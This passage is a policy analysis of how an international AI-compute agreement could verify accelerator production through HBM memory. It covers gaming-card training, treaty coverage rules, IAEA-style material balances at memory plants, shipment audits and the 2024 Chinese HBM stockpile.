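DRAM can also be bonded directly onto the processor, which makes the connections very short and the bandwidth potentially enormous. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory designer PieceMakers is pursuing this approach for running models. The difficulty is capacity, because one DRAM layer the size of a very large processor (800 square millimeters) would hold only 16 to 30 gigabytes at the densities SemiAnalysis measured for HBM3 and DDR4 dies. Rubin has 144 gigabytes of HBM for each of its two compute dies, so matching it would take five to nine layers on top of a processor that produces a great deal of heat. A manufacturer able to do that would have most of the skills needed to make HBM. A processor with a single layer is more realistic and could run a small model very fast.

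### Training runs on gaming cards

University groups have trained small models on gaming cards for years because the cards are cheap. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) compares machines for training Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters. Eight RTX 3090s, which are gaming cards without HBM, take 30 days. Four H100s, which have HBM, take eight or nine. The H100 machine costs about $130,000, and the RTX 3090 machine costs about $21,000 at the paper's component prices. Spread over five years of use, the hardware cost per training run is roughly $340 on the RTX 3090s and $600 on the H100s, before electricity.

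*Puro-2B* (2026) describes a two-billion-parameter model trained on RTX 5090s for less than $5,090. The team calculated that these cards deliver about 2.7 times as much computing per dollar as H200s. It kept them at about 73 percent of their peak, which it attributes partly to the model's small size. The team says cost and policy had put NVIDIA's newer data center accelerators out of its reach.

Larger models do not fit in the cards' memory, so researchers keep most of the data in the host computer's ordinary DRAM and copy over the data for each step. The RoundPipe system does this on a server with eight RTX 4090s, which costs $2.32 an hour, compared with $8.16 for a server with eight A800s, an older NVIDIA accelerator with HBM. The gaming cards were cheaper per token for every model tested. Schultheis and Alistarh train models of up to 32 billion parameters on four RTX 4090s at around 50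 percent of peak.

In *Exploiting Block Coordinate Descent for Cost-Effective LLM Model Training*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead change the training method, updating one block of parameters at a time to reduce the memory needed for gradients and running averages. They report moving the training of a seven-billion-parameter model from A100s to RTX 4090s at a quarter of the hourly cost, with no loss of accuracy.

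Fitting a model on a card is much easier than training it in a reasonable time. *MegaTrain* (2026) shows a single RTX 3090 training a 14-billion-parameter model at 30 trillion operations per second, using 251 gigabytes of host memory. Training is usually estimated to take six operations per parameter per token, and a common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so one card would need about 25 years.

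A party with many cards could do far more. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. An RTX 4090 running at half its peak speed would take 3.4 million hours to perform that many, so about 1,600 cards could do it in 90 days. Renting them at the RoundPipe server's price would cost about $1 million. The run could train a 32-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens, so each group of four cards could work the way Schultheis and Alistarh describe.

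None of these experiments shows that 400 such groups would work together at the same efficiency. The groups would have to combine their gradients over a network, and they would lose some time to waiting and to replacing failed cards. But even if efficiency fell by half, the run would need about 3,200 cards, which is a small number for a state.

### Mandatory, or only cheaper?

AI Frontiers calls HBM "effectively mandatory" for high-performance accelerators and argues that a maker using an older generation of HBM will have an inferior product, however fast its processors are. Tom's Hardware said in late 2026 that training-class chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, still need HBM.

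A party that could not get HBM might simply accept the higher cost of doing without it. SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall* puts the price of HBM at three or more times that of DDR5 per gigabyte. Buyers pay this because HBM saves them money by reducing the processors, links and electricity they need. Three RTX 5090s, which don't use HBM, together have more memory bandwidth than an H200 but less capacity, and NVIDIA rates them at a total of 1,725 watts, compared with 700 for the H200.

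Industry practice cannot show whether training requires HBM, because companies that can buy it have had little reason to find out how well they could manage without it. The size of the prohibited training run matters more. At 10²⁴ operations, the gaming-card results suggest that HBM is convenient but not necessary. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need around 160,000 RTX 4090s for 90 days, and it would probably involve a much larger model, split across slow links. No published run on gaming cards comes close to that scale. For an agreement concerned only with training that large, "effectively mandatory" is a reasonable but untested working assumption.

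### Three ways to write the rule

An agreement could cover any package that contains HBM. Inspectors at a memory plant could apply this rule without knowing where the stacks were going. The rule would miss every design described above, from gaming cards to Cerebras' wafers. It would also cover some consumer electronics that contain HBM but, according to BIS, are of no concern for advanced AI.

A rule based on performance avoids most of these omissions. Scher and colleagues measure chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each input. An H100 scores 15,824. Their treaty covers any connected group of AI chips with more computing capacity or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. They consider memory less important than operations per second and include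 it to prevent illicit training spread over many sites.

The computing and memory limits cover different hardware. Forty-three first-generation Groq chips would exceed the computing limit with less than 10 gigabytes of memory between them. Two of Qualcomm's LPDDR cards would exceed the memory limit, whatever their speed. Fifty-four RTX 4090s would also exceed the memory limit, and the draft explicitly accounts for hardware that was not designed for AI but can be used for it.

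Limits on single chips work less well. BIS (2026) uses two such limits to decide which accelerators may receive case-by-case review for export to China: a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and MI325X are under both. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the bandwidth figure covers all traffic between the chip and DRAM, so it includes GDDR and LPDDR but not SRAM. If a treaty used these limits, a party could stay under them with any number of gaming cards or Groq chips.

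The United States has since also adopted a limit on groups of chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule requiring a license for accelerators bound for data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. That equals about 760 H100s, or 47 times the draft treaty's computing limit.

A performance rule is weak because inspectors cannot see performance in a factory. A GDDR chip leaving a memory plant may end up in a games console or a training cluster. Published specifications can also mislead. *Puro-2B* notes that NVIDIA limits the RTX 5090 to half its real speed for the type of arithmetic normally used in training. A party that designed its own chips could impose a similar limit and remove it later.

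The remaining option is to define coverage by the package. A January 2025 US rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, presumes that logic chips made with advanced processes are restricted AI chips. As ArentFox Schiff explain, an approved packager can overcome this presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

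This test suits packaging plants, where inspectors can look for memory stacks beside a processor and estimate its transistor count from the die's area and manufacturing process. But Groq's first chip, with 26.8 billion transistors, would pass as harmless, while the RTX 5090's processor, with 92 billion, would not. The test also depends on the packager being honest. The November 2026 rule narrowed the use of packagers' attestations for designers in China and some other countries, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chip designers must now generally be approved or authorized themselves.

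| Rule | Main omissions | Harmless products it catches | Where inspectors can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component: contains HBM | SRAM, GDDR, LPDDR and bonded-DRAM designs | Some consumer electronics | Memory and packaging plants |
| Performance: computing and memory per cluster | Chips with hidden or disabled capacity | Large groups of gaming cards used for graphics | Data centers; design files at logic fabs |
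| Package: HBM and transistor count | Small SRAM chips used in large numbers | Large gaming and server processors | Packaging plants |

The best choice is to define what the parties may own by performance and to use the component rule to decide what inspectors count in memory plants. HBM would then be a monitored material, much as uranium is under nuclear agreements, and the limit would still cover chips without it. Inspectors would have to count those chips elsewhere, most likely at the logic fab.

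The performance limit should be based mainly on operations per second. RoundPipe and MegaTrain both keep most of a model's training data in the host computer's DRAM, which a limit on accelerator memory does not cover. A party can buy more of that DRAM from any server supplier, but moving the arithmetic off the accelerators would slow training enormously.

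## Balancing the accounts: how many accelerators a given output allows

If HBM is the monitored material, inspectors need to convert a memory plant's output into a number of accelerators. They also need to know how many accelerators could go undetected because of errors in their count.

### Three limits on production

A party needs processor dies, HBM stacks and space on a packaging line, and a surplus of two does not make up for a shortage of the third. Each of them limits the number of packages that the party can start to assemble:

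Processor limit = logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ processor dies per package

Memory limit = DRAM wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield ÷ (DRAM dies per stack × stacks per package)

Packaging limit = packaging wafers × packages per wafer

Some packages then fail, so the number of finished accelerators is at most:

Accelerators = packaging yield × the smallest of the three limits

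Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much of the world's chip supply goes into accelerators, uses these relations in reverse. It starts from the number of accelerators sold and divides by the yields to find the wafers consumed. Packaging yield affects every component because the dies and stacks in a failed package are normally lost with it.

Stockpiled parts raise the limits. A party with 80,000 spare memory stacks could start 10,000 more eight-stack packages than its current memory output allows. Each stack also needs one good base die, so the supply of base dies limits the number of stacks.

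### A month of B300 production

NVIDIA's Blackwell-generation B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM3E. A 12-layer stack holds at most 36 gigabytes, according to an SK hynix announcement on TechPowerUp, so the B300 needs eight stacks. Its two processor dies are the same size as those in the closely related B200. In its cost estimate for the B200, Epoch AI puts each die at about 800 square millimeters and the die yield at 40 to 70 percent, most likely 60.

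About 61 such processor dies fit on a 300-millimeter wafer if the outer 3 millimeters are unusable. An HBM3E stack measures about 11 by 11 millimeters, and a wafer holds about 500 DRAM dies of that size. Two processor dies and eight stacks cover about 2,570 square millimeters. Adding 10 percent for gaps makes the interposer a square about 53 millimeters on a side, and 16 of these fit on a packaging wafer.

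The memory yield comes from Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Reveals Trade Secrets*, which reported in May 2024 that SK Hynix's HBM3E yield was close to 80 percent. The example uses a packaging yield of 90 percent. Epoch AI gives a range of 65 to 95 percent for the B200. TSMC claims more than 98 percent for even larger packages, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. Only the wafer counts are invented.

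| | Processor dies | HBM | Packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers started in a month | 7,000 | 30,000 | 8,000 |
| Units per wafer | 61 dies | 500 DRAM dies | 16 packages |
| Yield before packaging | 60% | 80% | – |
| Good units | 256,200 dies | 12 million dies, or 1 million stacks | 128,000 places |
| Needed per accelerator | 2 dies | 8 stacks | 1 place |
| Packages the party can start | 128,100 | 125,000 | 128,000 |
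| Accelerators at 90% packaging yield | 115,290 | 112,500 | 115,200 |

Memory is the scarcest component here, so the party can make at most 112,500 B300s a month. An outsider could not have worked this out from wafer starts alone. The same wafers would give about 55,500 accelerators at a die yield of 40 percent and a packaging yield of 65 percent, and 118,750 at the top of both ranges. The 80 percent yield for memory may also cover only stacking. If it does, and a fifth of the DRAM dies fail before that step, the memory limit drops by a fifth.

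The most useful input to measure is the one that limits production. In 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's HBM by value but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies, according to Epoch AI, which expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*). While it lasts, counting HBM stacks gives a fairly tight ceiling on the number of accelerators. The ceiling from counting logic wafers is very loose, because TSMC made roughly 192,000 wafers a month on its 5-nanometer family in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the example needs only 7,000.

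### Stacks per accelerator

The ceiling also depends on how many stacks each accelerator uses. Before packaging losses, a million stacks would supply 125,000 B300s or about 167,000 H100s, which SemiAnalysis' *AI Capacity Constraints* describes as having six stacks each. NVIDIA's coming Rubin Ultra should have 12, according to The Korea Times (2026), so a million stacks would supply about 83,000 of them. TSMC expects packages with up to 24 stacks by 2029.

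A party short of memory could instead put fewer stacks in each accelerator. Huawei's Ascend 910B has four, so a million stacks would be enough for 250,000 of them, each with less memory and bandwidth. An agreement that capped accelerators and assumed eight stacks in each could therefore underestimate their number by a factor of two. Capping the stacks themselves would be safer, as would calculating the number of accelerators from the fewest stacks a useful one could have.

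Mixing up dies and stacks causes a much larger error. AI Frontiers estimated that China could produce seven million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for about 600,000 chips at eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent packaging yield. That figure is right only if "dies" means stacks. Seven million actual dies, stacked eight high, would be enough for about 77,000 chips at the same yield. The same article converts 13 million stockpiled stacks into 1.6 million Huawei accelerators without allowing for packaging losses. A 70 percent yield would reduce that to 1.1 million.

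### Balancing a memory plant's account

Nuclear inspectors check declared plants with a material balance, which compares what enters a plant with what leaves it, is scrapped or remains in stock. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the difference "material unaccounted for" in its safeguards glossary. With scrap listed separately from shipments, the equation is:

Unexplained remainder = opening stock + receipts − shipments − scrap − closing stock

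The remainder should be zero at a plant that handles only whole items, such as fuel assemblies, and inspectors investigate if it is not. Some remainder is normal at plants that handle powders or liquids, because nobody can measure these perfectly.

An HBM plant handles countable items, so inspectors could in principle balance its account exactly. But if they counted only the wafers going in and the stacks coming out, they would have to estimate the losses in between from the plant's yield, and their account would be as uncertain as one for powder or liquid.

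Suppose the memory plant in the example opens the month with 3 million DRAM dies in stock, in any form from wafers to finished stacks. During the month it starts wafers containing 15 million more, ships a million stacks containing 12 million dies, and records 2.95 million dies as scrap. It closes the month with 3.02 million in stock. That leaves 30,000 dies unaccounted for, enough for 2,500 stacks or about 280 B300s.

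Whether 30,000 missing dies are suspicious depends on the standard error of the remainder, which is the typical size of the difference that honest counting errors would produce. If the errors in the separate counts are independent, the standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares. With an error of 60,000 dies in the scrap and 10,000 in each stock count, it is about 62,000 dies, so a remainder of 30,000 could easily come from counting errors alone. If inspectors could reduce the errors to 3,000 dies for the scrap and 1,000 for each stock count, the standard error would be about 3,300. A remainder of 30,000 would then be nine standard errors from zero, well above the two or three at which the IAEA usually raises an alarm.

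Epoch AI has in effect drawn up such an account for the whole world from public information. It estimates HBM sales each quarter and subtracts what the four large American designers used. In the fourth quarter of 2024, this left 36 percent of the supply, worth about $2.65 billion, without a known user. Chinese companies were then stockpiling HBM before the American restrictions took effect. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped them about seven million stacks that December, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the supply without a known user.

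So even a crude balance can reveal a very large diversion, at least in hindsight, but it is far too crude to verify an agreement. The four designers used about 90 percent of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025. At $15 a gigabyte, the remaining $3.5 billion would buy the memory for about 810,000 B300s. Epoch AI warns that this remainder includes purchases by other buyers, stock and errors in its model.

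### What one percentage point of yield can hide

At a yield of 80 percent, a plant that makes a million good stacks a month has started enough dies for 1.25 million. If its operator reports a yield of 79 percent, the plant appears to have made 12,500 fewer stacks than it did. Those stacks are enough for 1,562 packages, or about 1,400 finished B300s after packaging losses. Over a year, the operator could divert enough stacks for nearly 17,000 B300s.

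This is an error of 1 percent in the dies started. The IAEA expects about the same uncertainty when it balances the account of a plutonium reprocessing plant, and 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment. An HBM account that relied on a yield estimate accurate to within one percentage point would therefore be about as precise as the account of a reprocessing plant, which is one of the hardest kinds of nuclear plant to measure.

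The problem can get worse over time. Random errors partly cancel, so twelve independent monthly errors of 12,500 stacks combine to about 43,000. A systematic error of 12,500 stacks a month adds up to 150,000 over the same period because it is always in the same direction. A wrong assumption about a plant's yield usually causes a systematic error, and an operator who wanted to deceive inspectors would make sure the error was systematic.

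### A quantity worth detecting and a time to detect it

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear weapon. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The figure allows for losses in manufacturing, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon.

An HBM agreement could similarly define a quantity as the number of stacks a party would need for a prohibited training run. NVIDIA lists the B300's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic as about 2.25 petaflops. In 90 days at half that speed, around 114 B300s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Making them would take about 1,000 stacks, including those lost in packaging. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 11,400 accelerators and 100,000 stacks.

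An operator who understated the yield by one percentage point would have the smaller quantity in two and a half days and the larger one in eight months. If the quantity were instead the draft treaty's group limit of 1,280 gigabytes, five B300s, which contain 40 stacks, would exceed it. No plausible account of a plant making a million stacks a month could detect the loss of 40.

The standard error determines how large a diversion inspectors could detect. Suppose they accept a false alarm in 1 percent of honest months and want a 90 percent chance of catching a real diversion. If errors are normally distributed, they can achieve this only for diversions of at least 3.6 standard errors. With a standard error of 12,500 stacks, they could reliably detect the loss of about 45,000 stacks in a month, enough for about 5,100 B300s. They would catch a party that took 100,000 stacks at once, which the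 IAEA would call an abrupt diversion, but would probably miss one that took the same number over eight months, a protracted diversion. To catch the protracted diversion as well, they would have to keep any systematic error in the yield below about 0.28 percentage points. Detecting a loss of 1,000 stacks in a month would require a standard error of no more than about 280 stacks.

Detection also has to come in time. The IAEA bases its timing on how long a state would need to turn diverted material into weapon components, assuming the necessary facilities already exist. It estimates this time at seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel.

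The comparable assumption for HBM is that a party already has processor dies and a secret packaging line. Epoch AI estimates that packaging starts about eight weeks before an accelerator ships, with a range of six to ten. Diverted stacks could therefore become accelerators in about two months, followed by a 90-day training run. If stacks were diverted at the start of a month, an inspectorate that balanced each plant's account monthly would have about four weeks after the balance to investigate before the first accelerators were ready. It would have longer if the diversion came later in the month. Annual accounts, however accurate, could come after the training run was over.

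### Counting the scrap

Inspectors can avoid most of the yield problem by counting the dies that fail. A wafer's design fixes the number of dies on it, so counting wafers gives almost exactly the number of dies that enter the plant. Finished stacks are also easy to count. Scrap is harder to measure, as it is in nuclear plants. The IAEA's standard for a separate scrap store allows an uncertainty of 4 percent. Our example plant should lose 3 million dies in a month, so the uncertainty would be 120,000 dies, or 10,000 stacks. This is only slightly less than the uncertainty from an error of one percentage point in the yield.

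Dies should be easier to count than nuclear waste, since they are solid and nearly identical. A count accurate to one in a thousand would reduce the error from scrap to 3,000 dies, or 250 stacks. That is precise enough for even the smaller quantity, provided the stock counts are equally accurate. The plant would have to keep every failed die and every piece of a broken wafer until inspectors had seen it, which could be inconvenient in a cleanroom.

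An accurate count does not help if the operator controls what goes into the scrap bin. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as discards and waste, that an operator can adjust until the account balances. A memory maker could write off 12,500 good stacks as scrap, put dummies in the bin in their place, and report a remainder of zero.

Inspectors can detect dummies among scrapped dies by checking a small random sample. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is N(1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of items, D the number of false ones and β the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 150,000 of 3 million scrapped dies are dummies, inspectors need to check only 47 for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. If 12,000 are dummies, the number in 1,000 stacks, they need to check 576.

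These numbers hold only if inspectors recognize every dummy they examine. A cheating operator could use failed dies left over from an earlier month as dummies, so inspectors would need to record die or wafer markings and watch the plant destroy the scrap after each count. They would also need to retest some rejects, because a stack that misses NVIDIA's speed requirement may still work in a slower accelerator, and a party building in secret might accept it.

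Test records provide a second count. Memory makers test the dies on the wafer and the stacks after assembly, so a plant's machines should have logged every die that it reports as scrap. Inspectors could compare the number of passes at one test with the number of units that arrive at the next. They would need to check each test separately, because "yield" has no single meaning. TweakTown's *Samsung's 1c DRAM yields leap* reports an internal Samsung goal of 60 percent in cold tests and 70 to 80 percent in hot tests for the DRAM in HBM4. If each die must pass both and the failures are independent, the overall yield would be 42 to 48 percent. The operator runs the testers, however, so their logs are useful mainly for comparison with a physical count.

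Buyers can provide a count that the memory maker does not control. In nuclear accounting, the shipper/receiver difference is the gap between what one plant reports sending and what the next plant measures on arrival. For memory stacks, which are counted as whole units, this difference should be zero once deliveries in transit have arrived. A foundry that supplies base dies can also report how many it sent, which limits the number of stacks a plant could have made. These counts are much weaker evidence if all the companies answer to the same government.

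The packaging plant also produces scrap. In the example, 12,500 packages fail each month, and they contain 100,000 stacks, which equals the larger quantity worth detecting. Epoch AI treats these stacks as lost, which is reasonable for a commercial plant. But according to SemiAnalysis, buyers in China could desolder the stacks from the Taiwanese packages that exploited the BIS exemption. Recovering a stack from a properly bonded package should be much harder. An inspectorate could have failed packages destroyed as well, so that it doesn't have to rely on that difficulty.

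### Low and changing yields

Inspectors who estimate scrap instead of counting it will be least accurate at plants with low yields. To make a million good stacks at 60 percent yield, a plant has to start enough dies for 1.67 million. One percentage point of yield then equals 16,700 stacks, or about 1,900 B300s, which is a third more than at 80 percent yield. The plant also produces 2.7 times as much scrap as it would at 80 percent.

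Changing yields are a greater difficulty, because last month's figure is no longer a guide to this month's. TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026) relays a Korean press report that the yield rose from below 60 percent in February 2026 to 80 percent by August, an average of more than three points a month. At a plant that starts enough dies for 1.25 million stacks a month, inspectors who relied on the previous month's yield would undercount output by about 42,000 stacks, enough for 4,700 B300s. If they still used February's figure in August, they would undercount that month's output by 250,000 stacks.

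Inspectors also cannot estimate one company's yield from another's. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis judged Samsung's HBM yields worse than SK hynix's and Micron's. If a plant of the same size had a yield five percentage points above a rival's, inspectors who assumed the rival's figure would miss 62,500 stacks a month.

Each new product starts the process again. Samsung is developing HBM4E, the successor to HBM4, and its yield in reliability tests has passed 70 percent, according to Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026). TrendForce (2026) reports that SK hynix is working to raise its yield for hybrid bonding, which the industry expects to adopt gradually, but gives no figures. Memory makers rarely disclose yields, which they treat as core trade secrets. An inspectorate that counted both starts and scrap could calculate a plant's yield, so companies would want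 strict limits on who could see the accounts.

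## Auditing memory makers' shipments and customers

A party that declares every HBM stack its plants make can still divert some after they leave the plant. To track the stacks, inspectors would need the sales records of the memory makers and their customers. HBM suits this kind of audit because three companies sell almost all of it and four American designers buy most of it.

### What the books contain

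Auditors can check HBM shipments against supply contracts, which are signed long before delivery and set out the product, the volumes and roughly when the buyer will take them. Multi-year contracts increasingly tie up the capacity for leading-edge stacks, according to *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, a student policy analysis by Li, Anderson and colleagues. If a customer takes far more than it contracted for, the seller should be able to explain why.

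Each customer also has to qualify the product by testing samples with its own processor and package before buying in volume. The qualification files identify the accelerator that will use the stacks, and an auditor can use that accelerator's sales to estimate how many stacks the customer could plausibly need. An auditor would have good reason to inspect a firm early if it ordered a million stacks for an accelerator it had never sold.

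Memory makers keep production and test records by lot, a group of wafers that go through the plant together. They need these records to trace a fault to its source when a customer complains. Serial numbers would let an auditor trace individual stacks as well, especially if the memory itself stores the number.

The company that pays for a stack is often not the one that receives it. NVIDIA needs its memory at TSMC's packaging plants, for example, so an auditor would have to compare the invoice to NVIDIA with the delivery note signed at TSMC. The auditor would also have to check returns, because a memory maker could credit a customer for 5,000 faulty stacks, record them as destroyed and send them somewhere else. The auditor would look for evidence that the stacks came back to the memory maker and then appeared in its plant's scrap count.

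### From declaration to follow-up

The audit would start with monthly declarations from every memory maker, listing its shipments by product, customer and delivery site, along with returns and scrap. Packaging plants and accelerator designers would report what they received. Both sides should file before either sees the other's figures, so that the buyer can't copy the seller's number.

Inspectors would then match the two ledgers shipment by shipment, allowing for deliveries still in transit. Comparing only monthly totals would be much weaker, because a shortage in one delivery could cancel out an unrecorded surplus in another.

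US law already requires a limited form of matching. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets exporters send some older stacks to packaging plants in China, but only directly, not through a distributor. If the plant's owner is not from the United States or a listed allied country, the finished packages must go back to the exporter, which checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. A discrepancy above 1 percent is a "red flag", and the exporter may not ship more HBM to that plant or the chip's designer until it has resolved the problem. If it cannot, it must report the quantities, the companies and its own investigation to BIS within 60 days of finding the discrepancy. US export filings also have a separate license code for these shipments, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (2024), so they should be easy to find in customs data.

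An agreement on accelerator production would need stricter terms. One percent of a million stacks is 10,000, ten times the number needed to build enough B300s for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. Sixty days is about as long as it takes to package and ship an accelerator, so a report could arrive after the diverted stacks were in use. The rule also counts only the stacks in finished packages. At a packaging yield of 90 percent, an honest plant would be 10 percent short in every batch, and the exporter would have to explain the same red flag each time. It would be better to record failed packages separately and have inspectors count them.

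After matching the ledgers, inspectors would visit a sample of sites. Suppose a packaging plant declares 100,000 stacks in 2,000 trays, but 20 of the trays, which should hold 1,000 stacks in total, contain dummies. By the IAEA's sampling formula, inspectors would need to open 218 trays to have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one tray of dummies. Picking trays from the ledger and checking them on the shelves exposes missing stacks. Inspectors should also pick trays from the shelves and look for them in the ledger, to find stacks that nobody declared.

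Finally, inspectors would follow up any mismatch they could not explain. They could ask both companies for the original delivery documents and get copies from the freight company and the bank, which have less reason to lie. Deliveries to that customer could stop in the meantime, as under the BIS rule. If the companies still had no explanation after a few weeks, the inspectorate would report the case to the parties.

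Comparing the seller's ledger with the buyer's does not detect a sale that both leave out. Only an independent count of what the memory plant made would reveal the missing stacks, so a sales audit can supplement the plant's material balance but cannot replace it.

### The stockpile of 2024

The American controls of December 2024 are a useful test because Chinese companies bought a great deal of HBM just before the controls took effect. BIS published the controls on December 2 and required licenses for HBM exports to China from December 31. BIS said in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it would presume denial for companies headquartered in China and approval for most foreign companies operating there.

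AI Frontiers reported that Huawei and Baidu stockpiled six million stacks from Samsung before the announcement and that Chinese firms bought seven million more in the month after it. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gives a slightly different breakdown. It estimates that Samsung sold 11.4 million stacks, including the seven million in the final month, which implies earlier sales of 4.4 million. Other suppliers and routes account for the remaining 1.6 million of its 13 million total.

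Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.625 million accelerators before packaging losses, in line with the 1.6 million that both sources give. The final month accounts for more than half of the stacks.

In *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024) reported for Reuters in August 2024 that Chinese companies had increased their orders since early that year. One of their sources said China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The buyers ranged from Tencent to satellite manufacturers and mostly wanted HBM2E, which was two generations old. Micron had stopped selling HBM to China the year before, and SK hynix was concentrating on newer products. An auditor with full access to Samsung's books would have noticed the increase by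 the spring of 2024, and monthly declarations would have alerted inspectors several months before the press reported it.

The December shipments would have been obvious within days, since seven million stacks in 29 days is about 240,000 a day. A stack takes months to make, so most of them must have been finished or in production when BIS published its rule. An auditor who counted Samsung's stocks in November would have known roughly how many stacks it could ship before the deadline.

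But the auditor could not have stopped these sales under the HBM controls, because exporters did not yet have to comply with them. The US government had also given months of warning. IFP, an American think tank, says the plans leaked almost six months before December, and AI Frontiers counts nine months of signals. The stockpile is therefore evidence more of a badly timed rule than of poor information, at least for the first sale.

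AI Frontiers recommends announcing future controls with very little notice. Countries negotiating a treaty could not do that, since each would know for months or years what the others were proposing. They could instead agree early that the opening declaration will cover all HBM bought in, say, the previous five years, and that stocks bought during the negotiations will count toward any later limit. A party could still stockpile, but would gain much less from it. Inspectors would need the buyers' records to check how much of the declared stock was left.

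Huawei's production illustrates why. Patel and colleagues estimate that the company shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the older 910B with four stacks, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C. If all the rest were 910Bs, these accelerators would contain about 7.9 million stacks. At a packaging yield of 70 percent, Huawei would have used 11.2 million stacks, leaving 1.8 million of the 13 million for other companies or later use. At 90 percent, 4.3 million would be left, enough to start more than 500,000 additional 910C packages. An outsider cannot tell which yield is closer to the truth, but Huawei's stock records could show which.

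### Resale and the unofficial market

Samsung's sales records would not have shown an auditor where all the stacks ended up, because a seller's records normally cover only the first buyer. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold to Chinese customers who passed the memory on to Huawei. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that TechInsights found HBM2E from both Samsung and SK hynix in the 910C. Both companies say they stopped selling to Huawei after US controls in 2020, which may well be accurate, since the memory could have reached Huawei through other buyers.

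Taking finished products apart is therefore a useful check on the ledgers. If inspectors could read a lot or serial number on a stack inside an accelerator, they could look up who bought the stack and ask that company how it got there. One stack would be enough to open an investigation, but not to work out how many others had taken the same route.

Diversion has continued since the controls took effect. The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* describes HBM moving to China inside products that nominally comply with the rules. According to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026), a Russian summary of that investigation, a broker in Shenzhen said that an HBM3E stack cost several hundred dollars a year ago and now costs up to $4,000. At $15 a gigabyte, a 36-gigabyte stack would cost $540 through ordinary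 channels, so the broker's top price is about seven times as high. Reuters also reports unofficial prices several times the normal level.

Even this price would not deter a state. A thousand stacks would cost $4 million, and the 100,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $400 million, if anyone could supply that many. An inspectorate needs to know how many stacks are for sale, and the price gives little indication of that. It could have risen because enforcement improved or because Chinese demand grew. Epoch AI still considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production.

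Some of the memory on this market would be hard to find in a memory maker's current sales records, because brokers also offer stacks removed from old NVIDIA accelerators and surplus stock from manufacturers that canceled or cut back projects. An agreement could require companies to declare surplus stacks and sell them only to declared buyers. It would also have to cover retired accelerators, which owners now have a good reason to sell for parts.

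Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its Ascend 960DT, planned for early 2027, will rely heavily on memory from Samsung and SK hynix, and suggested that they obtain the memory themselves. If that is right, the purchaser could be a cloud company that has never designed an accelerator, and auditors who checked only chip designers would miss the purchase.

South Korean customs records give some idea of the scale of illegal exports, but not for HBM specifically. The Korea Customs Service found 243 billion won of attempted unauthorized exports of strategic goods from January to May 2026, compared with 198.3 billion won in all of 2025 (The Korea Times, *Customs agency uncovers $503 mil. worth of trade security violations*, 2026). The increase followed a crackdown, so it may reflect more searching as well as more smuggling.

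### Memory inside finished accelerators

Most HBM crosses borders inside accelerators rather than as separate stacks. BIS exempts this memory from the HBM controls because it considers the controls on the finished product sufficient. IFP disagreed in early 2025. At the time, NVIDIA could still sell its H20 accelerator to China, and Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million of them. At six stacks each, those orders contained 7.8 million stacks, more than Samsung shipped to China in the last month before the HBM controls. IFP wanted BIS to restrict data center chips packaged with HBM or to set a limit on memory bandwidth.

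The same issue arises with the H200, which also has six stacks. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* explains that the United States now considers sales to China case by case and applies a 25 percent tariff. A hundred thousand H200s would bring 600,000 stacks into China, but a memory maker would have recorded them as delivered to a packaging plant in Taiwan, with no entry for China.

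An agreement could have inspectors count memory stacks until a packaging plant joins them to a processor, and count accelerators after that. The plant would deduct eight stacks from its stock for each B300 it finished, or six for each H200, and add one accelerator to its output. The designer, the server maker and the data center would then each record receiving the accelerator. Inspectors would lose track of the memory at the packaging plant if they counted only stacks, and would count it twice if they counted both units after packaging.

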